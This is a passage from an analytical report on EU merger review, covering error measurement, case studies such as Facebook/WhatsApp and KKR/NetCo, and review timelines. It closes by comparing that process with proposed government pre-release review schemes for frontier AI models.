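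Large deals pose another problem. The average merger affects six markets, and it may lower costs in five of them and create a monopoly in the sixth. Rivals' shares would fall because investors would expect the merged company to be a more efficient competitor overall. The Commission would rightly require the companies to sell the business in the sixth market, but the researchers would count this as a needless intervention. They accept the point and call such cases "weak" errors. Prohibiting a good merger would be a clearer error, but prohibitions are too rare for statistical analysis. The researchers hope that a higher threshold removes most of the doubtful cases, but a threshold of 10% leaves only eight good mergers after the reform.

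Finally, investors make forecasts, as the Commission does, but they usually know less about the companies than officials who have read thousands of internal documents. When a share price conflicts with a decision, the investors may have been wrong, so the 2012 draft reports "discrepancies" instead of errors.

### Differences between the phases

Duso and colleagues found that, before the reform, a harmful merger was 31 percentage points less likely to be cleared unconditionally if the Commission had opened Phase II, holding other features of the case constant. But a good merger was also 51 points more likely to face an intervention if it went to Phase II. Both differences are unsurprising, since the Commission intervened in about four-fifths of the Phase II cases in this part of the sample.

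After the reform, the effect on false clearances reversed. A harmful merger was 28 percentage points more likely to get an unconditional clearance in Phase II than in Phase I, and Phase II no longer affected the likelihood of needless interventions. The researchers found the same reversal in their 2010 draft and concluded there that the Commission had become too lenient in Phase II.

The evidence for this is thin, because the sample contains only about ten unconditional Phase II clearances from after the reform. The comparison with Phase I is also skewed, because the sample makes Phase I look much stricter than it was. Companies gave commitments in 29% of the sampled Phase I cases from this period, but in fewer than 5% of all notified deals.

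A more basic problem is that the measure uses share prices from around the time of the first rumour, months before Phase II ends, so it cannot reflect what the investigation finds. If officials then find that customers have other suppliers and clear the deal, the study records a false clearance, even though the investigation did what it was supposed to do.

### Whether commitments remove the harm

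A clearance with commitments can also be a mistake if the commitments are too weak. This matters in Phase II, where such clearances are the most common outcome. Duso and colleagues tested the commitments by looking at share prices at the first rumour of a deal and again around the decision. If the Commission removes the harm, rivals should lose what they gained at the rumour. After a prohibition, their loss should equal the full gain.

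Before 2004, prohibitions came fairly close to this. For every euro the merging companies had gained when the merger was rumoured, they lost €1.27 when it was prohibited. Their rivals lost 44 cents for every euro gained, on top of a general fall in their shares. Commitments had no reliable effect of this sort in either phase. After the reform, Phase II commitments were even associated with further gains for companies and rivals whose shares had risen at the rumour. The researchers concluded that the Commission relies too much on commitments and prohibits too few mergers.

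Their sample had only 12 prohibitions before the reform and two after it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The test is also less suited to commitments, because a prohibition ends the whole deal, while a good commitment should remove only the gain from weaker competition and leave the savings in place. Investors often learn of commitments before the decision, when officials ask rivals and customers for their views. To allow for leaks, the researchers start counting 50 trading days before a Phase II decision, but only five days before a Phase I decision. Their result is a reason to check commitments afterwards, but it is weak evidence of how many failed.

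### What prices did after a clearance

A price retrospective is a more direct test than a share-price study because it measures what customers paid instead of what investors expected. Suppose the Commission clears the paint merger, and two years later hull coatings in Europe cost 9% more. Costs may have risen everywhere, so researchers compare Europe with a region the merger did not affect. If prices there rose by 4%, they attribute the remaining five percentage points to the merger.

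Heim and colleagues describe a growing number of studies of how merger decisions in Europe affect prices, efficiency, profits and market structure. The Commission published a detailed review of this research in 2015 and planned to do more of it.

A large price rise after a merger points to different errors depending on how the Commission cleared the deal. After an unconditional Phase I clearance, it suggests that the first review missed a problem. After an unconditional Phase II clearance, it suggests that the in-depth investigation wrongly dismissed concerns identified in the first review. After a clearance with commitments, in either phase, it suggests that officials identified the problem but accepted too weak a remedy. An average price change across all cleared mergers would combine these errors and could not show which part of the procedure needs repair.

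Even a well-measured price rise after a cleared merger may not mean the regulator erred, because officials must clear a deal when harm is less likely than not. Price changes also don't measure all the harm. If the merged paint maker stops developing a fuel-saving coating, customers lose a benefit that prices don't reflect.

The greatest weakness of price retrospectives is the choice of cases. A retrospective needs good data for several years before and after the merger, and a comparable market where no merger took place. Groceries, fuel and telephone contracts suit this method, but industrial products with secret, negotiated prices do not. Researchers also tend to choose mergers that looked likely to harm competition. If prices rose after half of the mergers they studied, that would not mean half of all clearances were mistakes.

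### Why errors in Phase I are so hard to measure

A random sample would solve the selection problem, but harmful deals are probably rare among Phase I clearances, and rare errors are hard to count. Suppose 1% of unconditional Phase I clearances are harmful, and researchers study prices after 300 of them chosen at random, including three harmful ones. If their method detects all three but wrongly finds harm in 5% of the harmless deals, it produces about 15 false findings. The researchers would report that 6% of the clearances were harmful, six times the true rate, and five out of six deals they identified as harmful would be harmless.

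The same method works much better for Phase II. Suppose that a fifth of the 65 deals the Commission had cleared unconditionally in Phase II by May 2025 were harmful. The method would identify all 13 and wrongly flag two or three harmless deals. Statistical studies are therefore better for checking in-depth investigations than for checking the first review, which decides more than nine cases in ten.

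Even with a perfect method, researchers who checked 300 random Phase I clearances and found no harm could not rule out a true harm rate as high as 1%. The Commission clears about 350 deals a year in Phase I, so it could be clearing three or four harmful ones each year. That is more than half the number it has recently sent to Phase II each year.

Since the law rules out sending random deals to Phase II as a test, researchers could study deals that came close to it. They could use a model like the one for the 25 years of decisions to find deals that were cleared unconditionally in Phase I despite high market shares and barriers to entry, then track prices in those markets. Harm should be more common there, so false findings would distort the results less. The study would not show the error rate for Phase I as a whole, only whether the Commission should escalate a few more deals, because these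 are the ones it would add first.

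## Individual deals: what quick clearance missed and what Phase II found

The harmful deals that the European Commission clears in Phase I are hard to count statistically. The files of single deals can show how a short review comes to depend on a doubtful fact, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and KKR's purchase of an Italian telephone network are well documented because the Commission later accused the buyers of misleading it. Almost no other Phase I clearance has led to such an accusation. Honest mistakes are even less well documented, because the Commission cannot reopen a case over a wrong forecast. The known failures therefore mostly involve false information.

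### Facebook and WhatsApp

In August 2014, Facebook notified its plan to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, for an announced price of $19 billion. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could match people's accounts on the two services, because it might then combine their WhatsApp data with their Facebook profiles to sell advertising. Facebook said in the notification, and again in reply to a request for information, that it had no reliable way to match accounts automatically. On 3 October, the Commission cleared the deal in Phase I.

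In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that let it link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission sent Facebook formal objections that December and fined it €110 million on 18 May 2017. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), such linking had been technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent".

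The Commission also held that the false answer had not changed the outcome. In 2014, officials had made an "even if" assessment of whether the deal would harm competition if matching were possible. They still found that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close competitors, and that users had plenty of other apps. In advertising, they found that other companies would keep selling targeted ads and that a large amount of useful data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control.

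The Commission was judging its own decision and had an interest in defending it. But the assessment dates from 2014, before the Commission knew that the answer was false, so it was not made up later as an excuse. It is harder to tell how thorough the assessment was. Officials would probably demand a buyer's plans for matching accounts if they knew it could match them, but they have less to ask about when they only suppose it can. The Commission called the breaches serious because they had kept it from having all the relevant information.

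Even so, the method suits a reviewer who is short of time. When officials cannot verify an applicant's answer within 25 working days, as is often the case, they can still check whether their decision would be justified if the answer were false.

### KKR and the Italian network

On 19 April 2024, the American investment firm KKR notified the European Commission that it planned to buy NetCo, the fixed-line network of Telecom Italia (TIM). The network's primary lines run from the exchange to the street cabinet, and its secondary lines run from the cabinet to the home. FiberCop, a joint venture between TIM and KKR, owned the secondary lines. The deal would give KKR sole control of both.

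Some internet providers run their own fibre to the cabinet and rent only the last stretch from FiberCop. They feared that NetCo would stop renting out bare fibre and sell them only a complete connection, which earns the network owner more. The Commission's decision describes in detail how officials handled this concern. It is annexed to *risposta alla consultazione di cui alla delibera n. 352/24/CONS*, a submission by AIIP, an association of Italian internet providers. More than 85% of the firms that gave officials an opinion expected the deal to harm the wholesale broadband market. NetCo would have 70 to 80% of the wholesale supply of bare lines.

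KKR argued that regulation would protect the providers. On 30 April, eleven days after the notification, Italy's telecoms regulator, AGCOM, had adopted rules on access and prices for the last stretch. The Commission declined to rely on them because they were so new and AGCOM was likely to replace them.

The Commission relied on the structure of the market and on existing contracts. The primary and secondary networks complemented each other and had not competed for these customers, so the deal would not reduce the number of suppliers. FiberCop also had seven long-term contracts giving providers access for 10 to 20 years. TIM and the providers disagreed about whether one of the clauses allowed FiberCop to end these contracts. On 23 May, KKR wrote to each provider that its contract remained in force on the same terms and that FiberCop would not use the clause. One provider told the Commission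 the next day that this seemed suitable to address its concerns. The Commission cleared the deal unconditionally on 30 May.

23 May was the 20th working day of Phase I, the last on which KKR could have offered commitments. The Commission cleared the deal on the 25th working day, the last day for a decision. If KKR had made the same promise as a formal commitment, the Commission could have attached it to the clearance, and KKR could then have lost its approval if it broke the promise. Instead, KKR made the promise to its customers in letters that were binding under Italian law. This gave them some protection, but the approval did not formally depend on KKR keeping its word. The Commission did not think the letters were necessary to keep the contracts valid, which may explain why it did not insist on more.

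When a merged company might shut out rivals, the Commission asks whether it would be able to, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether customers would suffer. Officials concluded that NetCo would lack the ability, so they did not examine its incentives or the effects on customers. This was logically sound and saved time, but it left the clearance without a fallback like the one in the WhatsApp case.

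The Commission also relied on KKR for much of its evidence, including the contracts and the market shares. KKR could not provide shares for the whole wholesale market, so the Commission used KKR's figures for bare lines instead.

KKR completed the purchase in July 2024. Providers later complained that FiberCop had raised their prices under existing contracts without their agreement, and the Commission opened a formal investigation on 24 July 2025. It sent KKR its objections on 19 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe* (2026) reports the Commission as saying that it had serious doubts during the 2024 review and relied on what KKR had submitted about the contracts when it cleared the deal. Its preliminary view is that KKR gave incorrect or misleading information, at least negligently, including on whether the terms would stay the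 same unless both sides agreed to change them. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said the evidence suggested that KKR may have raised prices for existing customers, in some cases significantly.

KKR rejects this. "We stand by the accuracy of the information provided," a spokesperson said in Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026), adding that the objections are not a final finding and that the clearance remains valid. TelecomTV's *What's up with… KKR & Telecom Italia, FTTP tech sector, Metronet* reported that, when the investigation opened, KKR said FiberCop was keeping its commitments to customers. KKR can now inspect the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026.

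The Commission has to show that KKR's description of the contracts was wrong or misleading when KKR gave it. Proof that FiberCop raised its prices would not be enough, because a company can make an honest promise and break it a year later. If the Commission proves its case, Phase I will have failed on the point that mattered most. An in-depth investigation would have given officials months to compare the contracts with KKR's internal pricing plans, though they might not have found anything.

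AIIP has another complaint, which a longer review would probably not have resolved. NetCo and TIM signed a 15-year supply agreement, renewable for another 15, with a discount that grows with the number of customers. AIIP calculates that a provider would need more than 18% of the market to get the full discount, and that only TIM can reach this level. The Commission had decided that the agreement fell outside merger law because it did not give KKR control of NetCo, and left it to other competition rules. AIIP's members compete with TIM, so its reading of the discount deserves as much caution as KKR's reading of the contracts. Still, a review of any length can miss a problem that falls outside its legal scope.

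### Fines and revocation

Customers and rivals can correct a company's claims about prices and market shares, but they know much less about what it is still developing. Elliott and colleagues list three recent fines for incorrect or misleading information: €110 million for Facebook, €52 million for General Electric and €7.5 million for the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich in 2021. General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich had not fully disclosed products or capabilities still in development. Government reviewers of AI models would face the same problem, because nobody outside the company has used an unreleased model.

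The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information. It does not have to show that the information affected the decision. A company can face a fine even if the deal never happens. In March 2024, the Commission sent objections to the insulation maker Kingspan over its planned purchase of a rival, Trimo, although Kingspan had already abandoned the deal, according to Steptoe's *Avoid submitting misleading or incorrect information during a merger review process*.

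Revocation is the heavier sanction, but the Commission can use it only if the clearance was based on a company's incorrect information or on deceit. The WhatsApp clearance stood because, in the Commission's view, the false answer had made no difference. An "even if" assessment therefore makes the decision more robust, but it also protects a company that gave a false answer from losing its clearance. KKR is more exposed to revocation because the Commission says it relied on KKR's submissions. KKR could still point to the Commission's other reason for clearing the deal, that the number of suppliers would not fall.

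By May 2025, the European Commission had revoked only one of its more than 9,200 clearances, for Sanofi's merger with Synthélabo. The two French drug companies notified the merger again and got a new clearance, with conditions. The Commission had also imposed fines under the merger rules in 16 decisions, but these include fines for other breaches, such as completing a deal too early.

These low numbers could mean that companies nearly always tell the truth, or that the Commission rarely catches them when they do not. The WhatsApp case came to light through a public change to WhatsApp's terms, and the KKR case through complaints from FiberCop's customers. If a company conceals something that never becomes visible to customers or rivals, the Commission may never learn of it.

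The cap on fines also limits how much they deter. Suppose the Dutch paint maker has a turnover of €6 billion, so the largest possible fine is €60 million. It is secretly developing a new hull coating and expects that telling officials would force it to sell a business it values at €100 million. By keeping quiet it gains €40 million, even if the Commission is certain to find out and impose the full fine. Only the risk of losing the whole deal would make disclosure the better choice.

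That risk becomes less believable with time. The Commission fined Facebook more than two and a half years after clearing the WhatsApp deal, and it sent its objections to KKR more than two years after clearing the NetCo deal. KKR has run the network since July 2024. If the Commission revoked the clearance, it would have to review the deal again. It could then demand commitments on prices or, at the extreme, order KKR to undo a purchase valued at up to €22 billion. Breaking up a national telephone network for a second time would also hurt its customers, so commitments seem more likely.

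### UPM and Sappi: what seven more months added

The Finnish company UPM and the South African company Sappi are the two largest makers of paper for magazines, books and advertising in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In December 2025, they announced a plan to combine most of this business in a joint venture worth €1.42 billion. The Commission opened Phase II on 28 April 2026. UPM (2026) called this a normal step when Phase I has not fully resolved the initial concerns.

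By then the Commission already had the main points of its case. Report.az's *UPM, Sappi paper joint venture may lead to price hikes* describes the Commission's concerns that the joint venture could close capacity and raise prices for two types of coated paper, and that rivals would have neither the ability nor the incentive to make up for it. The formal objections of 26 August 2026 similarly warned of higher prices and less choice for customers (European Commission, *Commission sends Statement of Objections over proposed joint venture*, 2026).

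In Phase II, officials examined UPM and Sappi's argument that European demand for this paper has more than halved in two decades, and that together they could close surplus mills in an orderly way while keeping supply reliable. In August, the Commission said it was "currently unconvinced" that savings or gains in resilience and environmental performance would outweigh the harm (Euronext, *EU says UPM Sappi deal could hurt competition print paper market*). The companies defended the deal at a closed hearing in September. *EU Antitrust Regulators Set to Block UPM-Sappi Merger, Sources Say* (Herman, 2026) reported that they had failed to persuade officials and that a veto was likely. In early October, the Commission sent a further letter maintaining its serious concerns.

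The longer review also led UPM and Sappi to offer remedies on 5 November. PaperAge's *UPM and Sappi Submit Remedies in European Commission Review* (2026) lists commitments on capacity, safeguards for customers and investments in cleaner production. The companies had ruled out selling any mills, and according to Herman's sources they would have struggled to find a buyer. Officials asked customers about the offer, and by 27 November UPM understood that officials thought it was unlikely to be enough for them to recommend approval.

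The Commission has not yet decided the case. Its deadline moved from 26 October to 11 November, and then by about another month. UPM expects a decision by the end of the year or soon after, and may go to court if the Commission prohibits the deal.

UPM also complained to the Commission's hearing officer, who protects companies' procedural rights, that officials had tested the offer in a biased way. In PaperAge's *European Competition Authority Says Remedies Proposed by UPM-Sappi for Joint Venture* (2026), UPM's chief executive, Massimo Reynaudo, says that large customers saw merit in the proposal and that officials seem to have made up their minds at the outset. This is one side's account, and the customers' replies are not public. But the officials who find serious doubts in Phase I belong to the same directorate that investigates those doubts in Phase II and recommends the outcome, so it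 would be natural for them to look harder for evidence that they were right. The full college of commissioners takes the final decision, which gives some protection against this.

In NetCo, KKR's letters about its future conduct helped to settle doubts within five weeks. UPM and Sappi have also made promises about their conduct, but after seven months these look likely to fail. This is probably mostly because UPM and Sappi compete directly for the same printers and publishers, while the two parts of the Italian network did not compete. Customers depend much more on a promise not to exploit them when a merger removes their main alternative.

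### Apple and Shazam: an investigation that found no harm

By May 2025, the Commission had cleared 65 deals unconditionally in Phase II, including four from 2018. One of the four was Apple's purchase of Shazam, an app that identifies songs, for a reported $400 million. The companies had announced the deal in December 2017. The Commission opened Phase II on 23 April 2018 because it feared that Apple would use Shazam's data to identify customers of rival music services, such as Spotify, and persuade them to switch.

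On 6 September, the Commission cleared the deal without conditions. It had found that Shazam's data was not unique and would give Apple no significant advantage, and that the app was not an important way for people to find streaming services. The investigation had delayed the deal by four and a half months. Apple completed the purchase later that month and said it would remove advertising from the app for all users, so the investigation probably delayed that too. Apple and Shazam also paid for lawyers and staff time, and officials spent months on the case when they could have worked on other deals.

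Sending Apple's purchase of Shazam to Phase II was unnecessary only in hindsight. Still, the Commission spent much longer on what Apple might do with data from a song-recognition app than on what Facebook might do with data from WhatsApp, which cost nearly fifty times as much. The serious-doubts test allows this because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

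## How long each phase takes in practice

Published figures on the length of EU merger reviews differ mainly because researchers start counting at different points. The European Commission keeps close to its legal deadlines when the count starts at notification, but reviews take two to seven times as long as those deadlines when it starts at the deal's announcement. For example, the Commission cleared Apple's purchase of Shazam four and a half months after opening Phase II, but almost nine months after the companies announced the deal.

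The table below combines three sources. Heim and colleagues counted from notification, while Cook (2017, *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*) and the law firm Dechert counted from the deal's announcement. For Phase I, Cook measured only the time before notification, so the table adds the 25 working days set by law for that phase.

| Type of review | Legal limit from notification | Average from notification, after the 2004 reform | Average from announcement |
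|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Phase I | 25 working days (1.2 months) | 22 working days | 3.3 months (2016) |
| Normal Phase I | 25 working days (1.2 months) | 24 working days | 4.8 months (2016) |
| Phase I with commitments | 35 working days (1.6 months) | 34 working days | 11.9 months (2025) |
| Phase II, including Phase I | 115 to 160 working days (5.3 to 7.4 months) | 121 working days | 15.5 months (2025) |

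### Counted from notification

Heim and colleagues measured 2,953 Phase I reviews and 92 Phase II investigations that ended between 1999 and 2008. Phase I took an average of 23 working days before the 2004 reform and 24 after it. Phase II, not counting Phase I, rose from an average of 80 working days to 92. The Commission therefore used nearly all the time it had. Simplified reviews were only about two days quicker than normal ones.

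The sample leaves out withdrawn deals and a few extreme cases, including Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft, which spent 246 working days in Phase II. Putting the three longest cases back would raise the Phase II average for the whole period from 84 to 88 working days.

Every type of review took longer after the reform, but the overall average stayed at about 25 working days because the share of simplified reviews almost doubled and the Phase II share halved. Heim and colleagues conclude that the Commission did not become less efficient, since it was settling more cases in a slightly longer Phase I instead of opening Phase II. That is plausible, but the same thing would happen if companies had begun to notify more harmless deals, and the study could control for only a few features of each deal.

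In these results, each additional market under investigation added about a third of a working day to Phase II, so a deal affecting 30 markets took roughly ten days longer than one affecting a single market. Phase II was almost seven days shorter if the Commission had recently examined another merger in the same industry. Each extra day in Phase I was associated with half a day less in Phase II, probably because officials had already collected some of the evidence.

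Workload made almost no difference to measured durations. Doubling the number of open Phase I cases per official would have lengthened a Phase I review by an estimated third of a day. This is unsurprising, because a merger is cleared automatically if the Commission misses its deadline. Durations are measured from notification, so they would not show whether a heavier workload made reviews less thorough or delayed notification.

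### Counted from the announcement

Cook, a partner at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in Brussels, tried to include the time before notification. The date when companies first contact the Commission is not public, so Cook used the date they announced the deal. The Phase I sample has 1,160 of the 1,857 decisions from six years between 2000 and 2016. The Phase II sample has 131 of the 202 decisions since 1990. Cook left out deals that companies notified within five days of the announcement or more than 300 days after it.

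In normal Phase I cases, the average time from announcement to notification rose from 53 calendar days in 2000 to 112 in 2016. In simplified cases, it rose from 46 days in 2005 to 65 in 2016, after peaking at 75 in 2014.

Cook reports averages but no medians, and a minority of very long cases raised the averages. In 2016 all Phase I cases took an average of 83 days, but 19% took 100 to 149 days and 14% took 150 to 300. If those two groups averaged 120 and 200 days, the remaining two-thirds averaged only about 50, so the median was probably below 83 days.

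For Phase II, Cook measured both the time to notification and the time to the final decision. The table adds Dechert's 2025 averages, converted from months.

| Phase II cases, average calendar days | 1990–1995 | 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to notification | 54 | 74 | 102 | 104 | 127 | 256 |
| Notification to decision | 152 | 156 | 178 | 186 | 210 | 216 |
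| Total | 206 | 230 | 280 | 290 | 337 | 472 |

In the early 1990s, the time from notification to decision was almost exactly the five months the law then allowed. It grew after the 2004 reform added extensions, but has hardly changed since 2011–2016. Nearly all the growth in total review time since then came before notification, where no legal limit applies. The 2025 column is much weaker evidence than the others, because the Commission concluded only two Phase II cases that year.

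Dechert also counts from the announcement to the Commission's decision, but includes only what it calls significant investigations, which in the EU in 2025 meant Phase II cases and Phase I clearances with commitments. The two Phase II cases in 2025 averaged 15.5 months, compared with 22.5 months for the five that ended in 2024. One of those five, Korean Air's purchase of Asiana, took 39.5 months, and without it the 2024 average was 18.2 months. The 2025 cases may have been unusually quick because neither involved commitments, which usually take time to negotiate.

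The increase is clearer over longer periods. Dechert's Phase II average was 11.7 months for 2011 to 2016, about 14.5 for 2017 to 2020 and 19.35 for 2021 to 2024. Cook's figure for 2011 to 2016 is similar, at 337 days (11 months), which is some evidence that neither firm's selection of cases distorts the result much. The only Phase II case that ended in the first quarter of 2026, Universal Music Group's purchase of Downtown, took 14.1 months.

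Phase I cases with commitments have become longer too. Dechert puts their average at 7.3 months for 2011 to 2016. It was 12.5 months in the first nine months of 2023, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023*, and 11.9 months in 2025. Two cases in the second quarter of 2026 took only about 7.8 months. In both, the companies could solve the competition problem by selling one business or plant, and they notified the Commission roughly five months after signing. Dechert still advises companies in this position to plan for 11 to 12 months.

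Settling in Phase I thus saves less time than the legal deadlines would imply. Under those deadlines, a deal settled in Phase I can finish up to 125 working days, or almost six months, before one that goes through the longest Phase II. In 2025 the average difference was 3.6 months, because the companies that settled had spent longer preparing before notification: ten months, compared with 8.4 for the two Phase II cases. If this holds in a larger sample, the threat of Phase II is weaker than the deadlines imply. In Garrod and Lyons's bargaining model, companies that lose less from delay offer weaker commitments.

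Companies may have to wait even after clearance, because the Commission sometimes forbids them to complete a deal until it has approved a buyer for the business they promised to sell. In cases with this condition from 2019 to 2025, approval came an average of 5.3 months after clearance in Phase I and eight months after clearance in Phase II. A company whose Phase I settlement took the average time and included this condition would therefore wait about 17 months from the announcement.

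### Why the totals exceed the legal limits

The difference comes from talks before notification and from suspended deadlines. According to Cook, Facebook notified the Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp 191 days after announcing it, so officials may have had months to study the deal before the five-week review in which they cleared it. Cook suggests that companies in such cases may accept long talks to avoid a Phase II investigation. Suspensions matter mostly in Phase II. According to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*, the Commission suspended the deadline in every Phase II review it opened or concluded in 2025.

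### How fast the fast track is

A deal that raises no competition problem and qualifies for the simplified procedure takes about three months from first contact, on the best available estimate. In Cook's 2016 figures, companies notified such deals an average of 65 days after the announcement. The Commission then needs at least 15 working days, the time it normally gives member states to react, and at most 25. The total is 86 to 100 calendar days, most of them before Phase I begins.

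Suppose the two paint makers do not compete, and their deal is an average simplified case notified on 29 January 2027. They would have announced it around 25 November 2026, and the Commission would clear it between 19 February and 5 March 2027. The five weeks set by law make up about a third of the time from announcement to clearance.

The date of first contact differs from the date of announcement. Cook says that in straightforward cases companies usually ask the Commission to assign officials within a couple of weeks after the announcement, which would make the wait from first contact slightly shorter. Some companies are also in no hurry, because another condition of the deal will take longer anyway. But others approach the Commission in confidence before the announcement, and Cook thinks this is the more common source of error, so the true figure may be somewhat above three months.

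A harmless deal that does not qualify for the simplified procedure takes longer. The 112 days before notification and 25 working days after it add up to 147 calendar days, or nearly five months. Cook advised expecting about three months for simplified cases, at least four to five months for normal Phase I cases and at least a year for Phase II.

These figures are ten years old, and the simplified procedure now covers more deals and requires less paperwork. The wait may now be shorter, particularly for deals between companies with no overlapping or related business. Since 2014 the Commission has accepted that such companies may not need to talk to officials before notifying. If they notify straight away, the fast track takes five weeks or less. In 2017, however, Cook found that officials were often reluctant to let companies skip these talks. Dechert describes simplified cases as far more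 predictable than significant investigations but does not publish their duration.

A&O Shearman reports a much shorter average of 18 working days for unconditional Phase I clearances in 2025, but that figure covers all the countries it surveyed, and it gives no separate figure for the EU. Its average for Phase I clearances with conditions is 66 working days, almost twice the EU's legal limit of 35, so the averages reflect other countries' rules and don't measure the Commission's speed.

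Three months would be a long time for a fast-track review of AI releases. American officials have sought at most thirty days of early access, about a third as long. A government that promised developers a 25-day review modelled on the EU's would limit only the shorter part of the wait, unless it also limited the time before the review starts.

### Who does the counting

Law firms produced most of these figures and chose which deals to count. Dechert leaves out about 97% of notified deals, so its averages are useful to a company that expects a difficult review but don't describe the typical merger. Dechert also sells advice to companies facing long reviews. Cook argues for fewer information requests, which would suit Cleary Gottlieb's clients. Both firms know the procedure first-hand and have no obvious reason to get dates wrong, but a review can look longer or shorter depending on which cases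 they include and the date they count from.

Heim and colleagues are academic economists with no clients under review. They wanted to include the talks before notification but could not get the data.

The Commission knows when the companies in every case first contacted it, and its account has not always matched the lawyers'. In March 2015 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said that the talks had become shorter for both normal and simplified cases after the reforms of January 2014. In Cook's data, the average for simplified cases fell from 75 days in 2014 to 58 in 2015, then rose again. The average for normal cases stayed at 90 days, then jumped to 112. Cook has no figures for 2013, the last year before the reforms, so it is impossible to tell from this data whether Vestager was right.

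A regulator can measure and limit the time spent in talks before notification, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does. A&O Shearman reports that the CMA's talks had been taking 65 working days on average, and that it now aims to finish them within 40. The CMA also aims to clear straightforward phase 1 cases in 25 working days, although the law allows 40. At the time of A&O Shearman's report, it had missed the 25-day target only once among its unconditional clearances since introducing it in June 2025.

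## Government review of AI models before release: laws, proposals and the 2026 record

No US federal law requires AI developers to wait for the government before releasing a model. Since the summer of 2026, developers have been able to submit their most capable models for a voluntary review of up to 30 days, slightly less than the five weeks of Phase I. The government has also intervened outside this review. In June 2026, it applied export controls to two Anthropic models three days after their launch.

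Several politicians and companies have proposed firmer forms of review. Their plans differ on almost every point that the Merger Regulation settles, including whether a developer has to wait before releasing a model.

### The schemes and their status

The voluntary review comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a framework with the industry. They met the deadline but would not publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met officials on 4 August and agreed to it. Outsiders know about the framework from the order and from journalists'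 sources.

On the day of the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asks Congress to make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has the staff and expertise. Later in June, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which offers lawmakers a range of options for blocking dangerous models. Neither proposal has legal force.

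Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act in the House. The text dated 22 July would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model by emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). In the Senate, a bill from Mark Warner would have given the government access to models 45 days before release, but it stalled on 29 September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September and had not published a text when Stan reported on the talks.

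An older Senate bill is closer to merger review than any of these. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. Developers can meet its requirements for the most capable models by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which several American companies have signed.

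| Scheme | What triggers notice | How long release waits | Second stage | If time runs out | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Developer offers a model that the government designates as covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None | Developer can go ahead | Nobody, under the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned release of a model among the most capable | Until CAISI finishes or a legal deadline passes (length not given) | None | Developer can go ahead | Nobody; CAISI only recommends changes |
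| Anthropic's framework | No advance notice; reports at release and every six months | No fixed wait | None | No deadline to miss | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
| FRONTIER Act | Public report before or at release | No wait, unless an emergency order of up to 45 days applies | Final order of 90 days, renewable | Order lapses | Secretary of Commerce |
| S. 5616 (expired) | Written notice with test results | No express wait | Optional review within 90 days | No rule | Under Secretary of Commerce |
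| EU AI Act and code | Training compute; risk report by release | No wait | No fixed stage; European Commission may test the model | No deadline to miss | European Commission |
| EU merger review | Turnover | 25 to 35 working days | 90 to 125 working days | Deal is cleared | European Commission |

### What brings a model under review

A company can work out from its accounts whether it must notify a merger, but an AI developer cannot determine on its own whether the American framework covers its model, because the threshold is secret. Trump ordered officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model during development, and Axios reports that companies want an answer early.

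As worded, the order's test measures only cyber capabilities, so the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The unpublished framework may be broader. Nolan cites reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the government's briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

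Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This is strange, because the review would then cover only closed models, whose release is easier to reverse. Nolan points out that it would also leave out models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. Some American companies that publish their weights are also unhappy with the exclusion, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. S. 5616 would have treated publishing a model's weights like any other release.

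The other schemes mostly use training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model. Like turnover, it can be calculated in advance, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. S. 5616 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure, while the EU uses 10²⁵. Anthropic also proposes 10²⁵, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

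A compute threshold can become outdated. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggests lawmakers may then want a threshold based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act could adapt poorly to that change. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says officials could raise the Act's thresholds by rule, but mentions no power to lower them.

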